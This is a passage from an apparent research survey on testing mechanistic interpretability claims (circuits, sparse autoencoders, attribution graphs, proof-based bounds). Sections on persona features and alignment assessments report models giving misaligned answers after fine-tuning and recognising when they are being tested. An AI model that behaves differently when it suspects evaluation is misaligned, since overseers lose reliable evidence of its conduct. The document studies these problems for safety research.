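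In the network, 85 subnetworks each computed XOR perfectly, and there were on average 536 consistent ways to label a subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. A second search, for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms, produced 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These alignments used individual neurons and groups of neurons, so the ambiguity arises even without the unrestricted maps that can fit any algorithm.

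The count of subnetworks overstates the problem for language models. Each subnetwork only had to reproduce the output with everything else deleted, and many would presumably fail a completeness test. The network also had only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests had few chances to expose a wrong label. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, so we can't assume that scale alone removes the ambiguity.

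### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did so on resampled prompts in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and found that the circuits changed considerably. A connection's measured importance varies between prompts, so its average depends on the sample. Because a cut-off decides which connections are kept, a small difference in the average can change the circuit. If the cut-off is 0.10, a connection that averages 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another appears in only one of the two circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

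Circuits with low overlap can still implement the same mechanism. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* all perform the same copying task, of a kind that induction heads carry out. The study varied how common the words were and ran each search three times in five Pythia models. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share divided by all connections in either, ranged from 37% to 79% depending on the model.

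Connections that the search selected for only one frequency band helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as they helped on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers ran the tests on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, the tests detected the difference. These results are strong evidence that the copying circuits are versions of one mechanism, at least at the level of whole heads and MLPs.

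### Analysts' defensible choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis much more widely. The study examined whether two analysts using the same tool on the same model would file the same explanation under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and combined published options for seven choices, including the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the size threshold. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers.

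| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27% |
| Random circuits, same size, statement about layers only | 38% |

The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, at 28%, attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

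However, many of these circuits were poor explanations. About a third had only ten connections, and the least accurate size group was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two names. A minimum standard of faithfulness would exclude such circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, but so did random circuits that large, so their agreement is uninformative. The 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how often careful analysts would disagree. The 27% is more troubling because it is not much better than the figure for random circuits.

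The circuits were also not interchangeable, unlike those in the copying study. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, and pairs of them agreed on about 92% of prompts. They would have agreed on about 90.5% if their mistakes were independent, so they mostly failed on different prompts.

### Whether a systematic account must be unique

Méloux, Portet and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume a behaviour has one correct mechanistic explanation. An argument for requiring this of a systematic account runs as follows:

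1. A systematic account states how the model produces a behaviour, as well as what the behaviour is.
2. On any given input, the model carries out one particular computation.
3. Two accounts that name different parts or steps can't both describe that computation correctly.
4. If two such accounts pass every test, the tests have accepted at least one false account.

Passing the tests would then establish an account only if no different account could pass them too.

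The third premise is too strong. A street map and a railway map of the same city show different things, and both can be accurate. They conflict only if they differ on the same fact, such as which of two stations is further north. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe motion with different quantities but make the same predictions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm in language models can stay fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

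Two accounts can therefore differ in their names, number of features and level of detail. But they must predict the same behaviour, to within their stated errors, on the inputs they both cover, and the same result for any intervention both can describe. In the three-dimensional example, removing one unit of the first SAE's first feature is the same edit as lowering the second SAE's first two features by 2/3 each and raising its third by 1/3. If accounts built on the two SAEs predict different outputs after this edit, at least one is wrong, and running the model with the edit will show which.

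The copying circuits come close to meeting this standard, but Mahale's circuits do not, because they behave differently on the same prompts. The "early layers" and "late layers" accounts might each be partly right, since the published indirect object circuit has heads that detect the repeated name and later heads that copy the other name. But someone who relied on only one account would wrongly predict the effect of ablating the other part.

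Accounts that agree on every prediction could still omit the same thing. Large and small SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens, so two dictionaries could match closely and both lack the feature that matters.

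## Which current sparse autoencoder results pass which tests

Researchers have run only a few of these tests on most SAE results, and a test that hasn't been run should not be counted as a failure. Nor does a study that set out to show that a feature exists fail because it leaves the rest of the computation unexplained. Three recent bodies of work show how much the claims and evidence vary: Anthropic's attribution graphs, OpenAI's persona features and the SAE findings in Anthropic's alignment assessments.

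### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to follow a model's computation from prompt to answer through sparse features. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that keeps the original's attention layers.

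In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Small errors also add up across layers. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs had an independent 96% chance of leaving the answer unchanged, the final answer would be unchanged only about half the time.

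To study one prompt, the researchers add each layer's reconstruction error back in and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the resulting "local" replacement model gives the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, points out that the match holds only for that input. The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are tokens, features, errors and possible outputs, and its edges show how much one node contributes to another.

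### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. An error node has no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there.

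Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% of its input from a token, and errors supply the other 20% in both cases. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Much of the difference in replacement could come from path length. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the influence is traceable at each step, 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7. Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score, whether or not the model's own computation is short.

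Neither score penalises a graph for leaving attention unexplained. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of induction. For multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise shows that the model copied the letter marked as correct, but not how it determined which answer was correct.

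The diagrams that people read explain less than the full graphs. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified diagrams in the papers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues did not score these diagrams because they omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

### Testing the graphs with interventions

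Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they had no precise way to measure this. They present their case studies as "existence proofs" from a biased sample of successes, and say that even the successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

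In the best-known case, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes such a graph as only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues intervened by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate representation of the state here. Substituting some places that are not US states also worked but needed stronger edits.

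Another case concerned planning in rhyming couplets. Before writing the second line, Haiku activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit". The researchers could change the last word by changing these features, but only at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. The other half might have involved no planning, or the transcoder might have lacked the relevant features.

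Ameisen and colleagues chose the feature groups and labels before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results. But some of the agreement was automatic, because their method holds the edited values in place up to a chosen layer, and features before that layer must respond to direct effects as the graph predicts. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Changes in the model's output are therefore the most informative results.

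Broader tests gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative effect of ablation. The graphs were therefore fairly good at ordering effects, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how well they predicted the sizes of those effects. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edit in the local replacement model and the original, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies compounded over later layers. Predictions of effect size could fail catastrophically, and larger dictionaries made this worse.

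### Whether the graph has the right route

A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case of this. In per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction.

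The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows a cross-layer transcoder misrepresenting a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the XORs, and the second combines them. The transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Intervening on the XOR values would expose the mistake. If both XORs are true and a researcher sets the first to zero, the network's answer becomes false, but the lookup table still gives true.

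The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In the usual version, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of the concatenated vectors it writes to later layers. If one feature writes a vector of length one to each of four layers, that length is √4, or 2. If four separate features each write one such vector, their lengths add up to 4. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing the intermediate steps.

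The evidence from language models is weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers. The two methods also gave different explanations of how the model continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer graph, this appeared to be pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering with these features changed "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same steering pushed the model towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". However, the researchers acknowledge that memorisation might be the correct explanation. A commenter penalised each layer's output separately in Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

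### Replications and follow-ups

Other groups have reproduced parts of the work. An August 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describes a Gemma-2-2B graph with the same step through Texas, again alongside shortcuts. Arora and colleagues later repeated one of the Haiku case studies using neurons and got similar results.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* re-examined the task in which GPT-2 chooses a later year. The cross-layer transcoder produced useful features but gave a somewhat different picture from the earlier circuit. Many features were active only for a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help to choose a later year. The joint report suggests that sparse transcoders tend to break a general computation into special cases. When a model adds numbers, for instance, they yield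 lookup tables where other researchers have found a helix-shaped representation of numbers.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) is the most serious follow-up for repeatability. It identified "neuron features", which closely match the input and output directions of a single neuron in the original model. In 13 public transcoders, these made up roughly half of the active features in late layers.

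They trained per-layer transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and checked which features had a strong match in a run with another seed:

| Dictionary size | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | About 9% |
| 1 million | 91% | About 1% |

The other features were also poor at reproducing how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Some may still be useful. Transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases that almost no single neuron represented. But a graph built mostly from features that disappear when the seed changes is weak evidence about the parts of the original model.

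*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers a useful check that does not require a known circuit. The check compares how well the model performs when transcoders replace one MLP at a time, when they replace every MLP but each receives the original activations, and when they replace every MLP and errors pass from layer to layer. Transcoders that copied every MLP's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three cases. The paper's own method, which breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations, balanced accuracy and sparsity better than standard transcoders of either kind. Part of this advantage may come from training it directly on the model's outputs.

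Researchers have also made the planning claim easier to refute. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that follow-up work on rhymes requires features both to predict the planned word before the model writes it and to causally affect that word. Features that only fit the poem's theme would fail this test.

### OpenAI's persona features

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause. They ran an SAE on GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using prompts that elicit the misaligned behaviour. They selected the features whose average activation had risen most, then steered the model with each one to see which affected misalignment.

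The strongest feature, "toxic persona", tends to activate on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less misaligned. Steering in both directions is much better evidence than amplification alone, because it also tests the feature in models that already show the behaviour.

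Searching through many features creates a risk of false positives. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect, the model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, and researchers collect 100 answers while steering with each feature. About three of the features will produce at least five misaligned answers by chance. A small effect found this way needs confirmation on new prompts, but chance can't plausibly explain a very large one.

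The OpenAI team also fine-tuned models on several kinds of bad advice and, for comparison, on correct advice. The toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones, so the finding extended beyond code. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its alignment. These results support the claim that the feature can control the behaviour and help detect it, but they do not show that fine-tuning produces all of the misalignment through this feature. By the criteria of Lamsiyah and colleagues, the steering results are moderate evidence that the feature plays a role in the mechanism.

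Research on other models supports the general idea of a shared persona, but not the particular SAE feature. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in a Qwen model by comparing average activations, without an SAE. Removing this direction also reduced misalignment in versions of the model fine-tuned on other data. Something similar to a shared persona may therefore exist in more than one model family, but finding it does not require an SAE.

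### SAE evidence in Anthropic's alignment assessments

Anthropic has used SAEs in safety assessments to find possible explanations for a model's behaviour, then examined those explanations with other tests. In 2025, its researchers ran prompts from alignment tests through versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from earlier and later in training and compared the feature activations. Features related to fake or suspicious content were more active in the later version. This suggested that the model was increasingly recognising the tests, which could partly explain its good scores.

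Two other kinds of evidence supported this conclusion. The model sometimes said it thought it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often in the steering experiment described earlier. Neel Nanda calls the work an influential case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The SAE helped find the problem, but the steering experiment gave the best evidence that awareness of being tested affected behaviour, and its best vector did not come from an SAE.

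The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described SAE features related to panic and anxiety that were active when the model repeatedly switched between two answers during its reasoning. The text of these passages also looked distressed. This shows that the features are associated with that kind of text, but not that they caused the switching or that the model felt anything.

The assessment of Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders, a newer method that translates an activation into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, these descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning. This agrees with the finding about Sonnet 4.5, but it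 doesn't confirm the earlier SAE features because it comes from a different model and method.

Evidence from SAE features may become more important, because Lindsey writes that investigations of recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator can use a feature as a lead without a complete mechanistic account, but has to check it against the transcript or training data, or test it with interventions.

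### The verdicts

The table also covers the Golden Gate Bridge feature, large dictionaries from laboratories and public releases, sparse feature circuits, and Goodfire's neuron study, which uses no SAE. "In part" means the result passed a limited version of the test or only some of its conditions. "Not tried" means the evidence considered here includes no such test.

| Result | Faithfulness | Completeness | Scrubbing or equivalent | Random sampling | Null models | Held-out prediction | Repeatability |
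|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | In part | In part | In part | In part | Not tried | In part | In part |
| Persona features | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | In part | In part | In part |
| Alignment assessments | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | In part | In part |
| Golden Gate feature | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | In part | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
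| Large dictionaries | In part | Failed | Failed | Passed | In part | Failed | In part |
| Sparse feature circuits | In part | In part | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Passed | In part |
| Goodfire's neurons (no SAE) | Passed | Not tried | In part | In part | Not tried | In part | In part |

Steering does not count as evidence of faithfulness, because it does not show how the model behaves when only the named features are active. Goodfire's study passes the faithfulness test because keeping only strong neuron activations barely raised the loss, which supports its claim about average predictions. Large dictionaries partly pass, because GPT-4 running on SAE reconstructions did well on loss recovered but poorly on equivalent training compute. Sparse feature circuits do well only when they include error nodes.

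**Completeness.** Attribution graphs show how much passes through error nodes but leave out how attention patterns form. Barez and colleagues also caution that these circuits may cover only part of a mechanism, because the transcoders only approximate the MLPs. Removing a sparse feature circuit eliminates the behaviour, but this test can miss backup mechanisms that depend on the circuit. Large dictionaries fail the completeness test because their errors contain structure that affects the model's predictions.

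Results on causal scrubbing or equivalent tests are mixed. Replacing Texas features with California features tests a stated intermediate step, but only in a few prompts. Goodfire's simulated activations undid most of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron. Large SAE dictionaries fail as a better set of units than neurons, because their features were no better at locating known variables in interchange tests.

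Large dictionaries pass the **random sampling** test because researchers have rated random features and scored whole dictionaries, though the scores have problems. Researchers rated many of the Golden Gate feature's activations, but they chose the feature rather than sampling it at random. They scored attribution graphs on prompts that included randomly chosen ones, but the explanations come from selected successes. For a companion essay to the Goodfire study, Cammarata sampled 500 neurons at random but judged them by a loose criterion.

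Steering with randomly chosen SAE features does not count as a null model, because those features are learned too. The persona study passes the null-model test in part because it compared misaligned models with ones fine-tuned on correct data. Large dictionaries reconstruct activations better than partly random ones do, but the two often have similar interpretability scores.

Sparse feature circuits pass the held-out prediction test because removing the features that people judged irrelevant made profession classifiers much more accurate on balanced data. Large dictionaries fail it because probes built on them usually generalised no better than ordinary probes. The toxic persona feature could identify misaligned models, but the researchers had found it by studying some of those models. In the alignment assessments, suppressing test awareness had the predicted effect, but the vector used to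 suppress it came from a method other than a sparse autoencoder.

**Repeatability.** Large dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared between 30% and 94% of their features, depending on the model and SAE design. Sparse feature circuits gave similar results in Pythia and Gemma. Goodfire's neurons are the same in every analysis, but another investigator could describe them differently.

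Large dictionaries are the only result that researchers have put through every test, and the only one that has failed any. The other results might also fail some if researchers tested them as thoroughly. Researchers have tested interventions mostly on selected features and prompts, and when they have tested random samples, they mostly haven't traced a mechanism. No SAE result in the table passes both the faithfulness and completeness tests.

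Sparse feature circuits are the strongest counterexample to this division. Marks and colleagues specified a range of sentences, measured faithfulness and completeness, and showed that people could use feature descriptions to improve a biography classifier on new data. But deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well as removing the features, and the grammar circuits small enough for people to annotate had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

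## What a passing account would need to show

A passing account has to meet all eight requirements from the earlier tests for one behaviour and one range of inputs. The table fills them in for the invented account of how Pythia-70M chooses between "is" and "are". The thresholds are illustrative.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and range | Which verb the model prefers after "The [noun] near the [noun]", for every pairing of 500 listed nouns, singular and plural |
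| Parts and links | Twelve features, their descriptions, the strength of each link, and a rule that turns them into a score for each verb |
| Error budget | With only these parts working, the preferred verb changes in at most 4% of sentences |
| Limit on what is left out | Unnamed sources supply at most 20% of the difference in score. After removal of any set of named parts, the circuit and the model differ by at most 10% of the original difference |
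| Tests fixed in advance | The plan names the ablation method and sample sizes, and allows three revisions of the account |
| Null comparison | The same search finds nothing within the error budget in copies of the model with random weights, or for a nonsense task |
| Held-out forecasts | For unused nouns and new pairs of interventions, the Brier score is at least 25% lower than that of a forecaster who has seen only inputs and outputs |
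| Repetition | A second team, with its own SAE, predicts the same result for 95% of the interventions that both accounts can describe |

Some of this is easy to check when the behaviour is narrow. The 500 nouns in two forms give a million sentences, and researchers can run them all, so the error rate has no sampling error. Twelve parts have 4,096 subsets, so researchers can also check completeness on every subset, which was impractical for the indirect object circuit. Swaps between sentences still need sampling, because a million sentences form a trillion ordered pairs. If 30 of 1,000 random swaps give the wrong verb, the estimated error rate is 3%, but the upper end of its 95% interval is 4.1%, so the account would narrowly fail a 4% limit.

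The thresholds should depend on what the account is for. A 4% error rate may be fine in a study of grammar but far too high for a safety monitor.

### False accounts that pass one test

The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows that a faithfulness test can be badly misleading on its own. Its author used a pruning method that searches for the smallest set of nodes able to do a task with everything else switched off. On a nonsense task, where the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Given enough nodes to choose from, a search can assemble a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

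Every other test has false accounts of its own. Suppose the model really does identify the grammatical subject and match the verb to it:

| Test used alone | False account that passes | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A circuit assembled by pruning | The same search on a nonsense task |
| Completeness | "The token embeddings choose the verb", since removing them destroys the behaviour | Keeping only the embeddings |
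| Causal scrubbing | "Something computes the right verb", which allows swaps only between sentences with the same verb | Requiring named intermediate steps |
| Null comparison | "The model writes 'are' if either noun is plural", which is right for three of the four combinations and so beats guessing | Singular subjects followed by plural nouns |
| Held-out forecasts | "The verb agrees with the second word", which is always the subject in this range | Swapping the feature for the subject's number |
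| Repetition | A shortcut that every dictionary of the same design tends to learn | Intervening on the steps that the shortcut skips |

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that cross-layer transcoders can skip intermediate steps, so the shortcut in the last row is a realistic danger with them. Two teams using the same design could therefore agree on a wrong account.

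### Retrying until something passes

A false account can also pass by luck. A researcher might try a different metric, another ablation method or a slightly different set of features. If a false account has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 independent variations is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of tries, so each of the 20 has to pass at the 0.25% level. This works only if researchers count every try, which is why the specification limits revisions.

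Stopping when the results look good causes the same problem. To fix this, Asiaee proposed in July 2026 using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version spreads the 5% risk over all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to 1. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin of error after 1,000 tests is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a researcher who commits to checking the results only once.

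A version based on betting, like the running score for recall described earlier, narrows the margin when the results vary little. On circuits for the indirect object task, it cut the margin after 2,000 tests from about 0.070 to 0.005.

Researchers can also look for failures without distorting the final estimate, by weighting the tests. Suppose a range contains ten equally common kinds of sentence and an account always fails on one of them. A researcher who notices this draws half of the new tests from that kind and half from the whole range. The account now fails 55% of the tests. Weighting each test on that kind by 0.10/0.55, the kind's share of the range divided by its share of the tests, returns the failure rate to the correct 10%.

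These methods make a score reliable without ensuring that it is meaningful. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee copied the activations of a 13-head circuit from intact prompts into corrupted ones. After 102 prompts, the test certified that this restores at least 90% of the original behaviour on average. A circuit with only three heads met the same standard after 110 prompts, so passing the test does little to show which heads belong in the account. The score also depends on the choice of interventions. One compressed image classifier matched the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

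### Compact proofs

A proof can cover a whole range of inputs without sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number just below it, then copies what it attends to.

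The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. Understanding the model makes a shorter proof possible. For instance, the structure of the attention head guarantees that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on many other inputs. The proof has to assume the worst possible values for anything the explanation leaves out.

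| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the structure of the attention head | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The bound falls to 70.2% partly because the explanation leaves things out. It also depends on the skill of the proof's author, since it drops to 34.9% without one algebraic trick for combining terms. A weak bound therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weak explanation.

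Small errors with no known structure prevented Gross and colleagues from shortening the proofs further. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 if it can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign. When the researchers approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

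They also had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs many layers from a single set of features. Its bound on the error grows from layer to layer:

error after layer ≤ K × (error before layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two activations. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound after four layers is 4.0. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

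Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. On average, the largest feature supplied 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80%, while its reconstruction loss rose by about 20%.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify an upper limit on the reconstruction error of an SAE or transcoder over a region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases. Such a limit would be useful in an error budget because averages can hide rare failures. In GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers, where attacks also found larger actual errors. Special training cut the limit for one SAE by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Some changes in the top 20 may be correct, since replacing one word with a synonym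 changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

Current verification software can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new set at each layer. The same limit applies to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It finds circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs and patches, and tests them on standard verification benchmarks.

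### A study with its bars set beforehand

In May 2026 an independent researcher published an account with four numerical thresholds chosen before the analysis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks how deeply brackets are nested and whether they match. McCann then tested whether the account carried over to four retrained models with the same input and output weights:

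| Test | Threshold | Original model | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence in outputs | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four pass |
| Largest mean squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| The same for ablation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement |

McCann reported the first result as a near miss, at 1.74 times the threshold, and attributed it mainly to the model's uncertainty between neighbouring depths. A deliberately damaged decoy scored nearly 1,000 times worse than the real model on this test.

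McCann acknowledges that the other three passes on the original model mean little. The account was a copy of the model with labels on its parts, so the weights had to match. For patching and ablation, McCann had planned to predict the effects from gradients, but in three of five models those predictions correlated negatively with the results. The replacement method's predictions equal the ablation effect by mathematical identity, apart from rounding. Fixing a threshold in advance therefore offers little protection if researchers can still change how they calculate the score.

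The failures on retrained models are more informative, but the models may still use the same algorithm. McCann found that an SAE trained on one Pythia-70M model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant average would. After a single rotation of the activations, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. A team that repeats an analysis on a retrained model should therefore allow for such a rotation. McCann labelled the parts of the bracket model only, and the Pythia experiments tested the rotation rather than a full account.

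### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the model itself easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

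One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, keeping only each task's circuit preserved performance, and removing it severely reduced performance.

The best evidence is a successful prediction of how a model would fail. Another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and the average determines whether the model closes a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long enough nested list as if it were not nested, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction doesn't provide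 an error rate, but researchers have rarely predicted a failure so directly from a mechanism.

The main obstacle to scaling is computation, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They write that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

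The nonsense circuit described above came from applying this pruning method to weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. In another test from the same post, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful runs found a circuit that was almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. The author set unused parts to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. A commenter recommends switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused parts, so that a circuit can't rely on a particular set being absent.

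These problems concern how researchers extract circuits, so the sparse models themselves may still be easier to understand than ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. OpenAI has also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. In an early test, changing the quote type in the sparse model's activations and translating that edit to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other kind of quote.

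### Objections to the standard

No account of a language model described here meets all eight requirements. The standard can still be useful, because it doesn't require an account of a whole model, and a failure on one requirement can show what to fix, as McCann's near miss did. A harder problem is that success on small behaviours may not lead to success on important ones. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Such methods suit agreement, but not necessarily sabotage, which could unfold over thousands of tokens.

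Another objection is that researchers will optimise whatever the standard measures. In the pruning experiments, the researcher switched to zero ablation because it produced smaller circuits at the same loss, and later regretted it. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides software that reports several checks together, partly because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Several scores are harder to game than one, but tests that an outside team keeps secret would give better protection.

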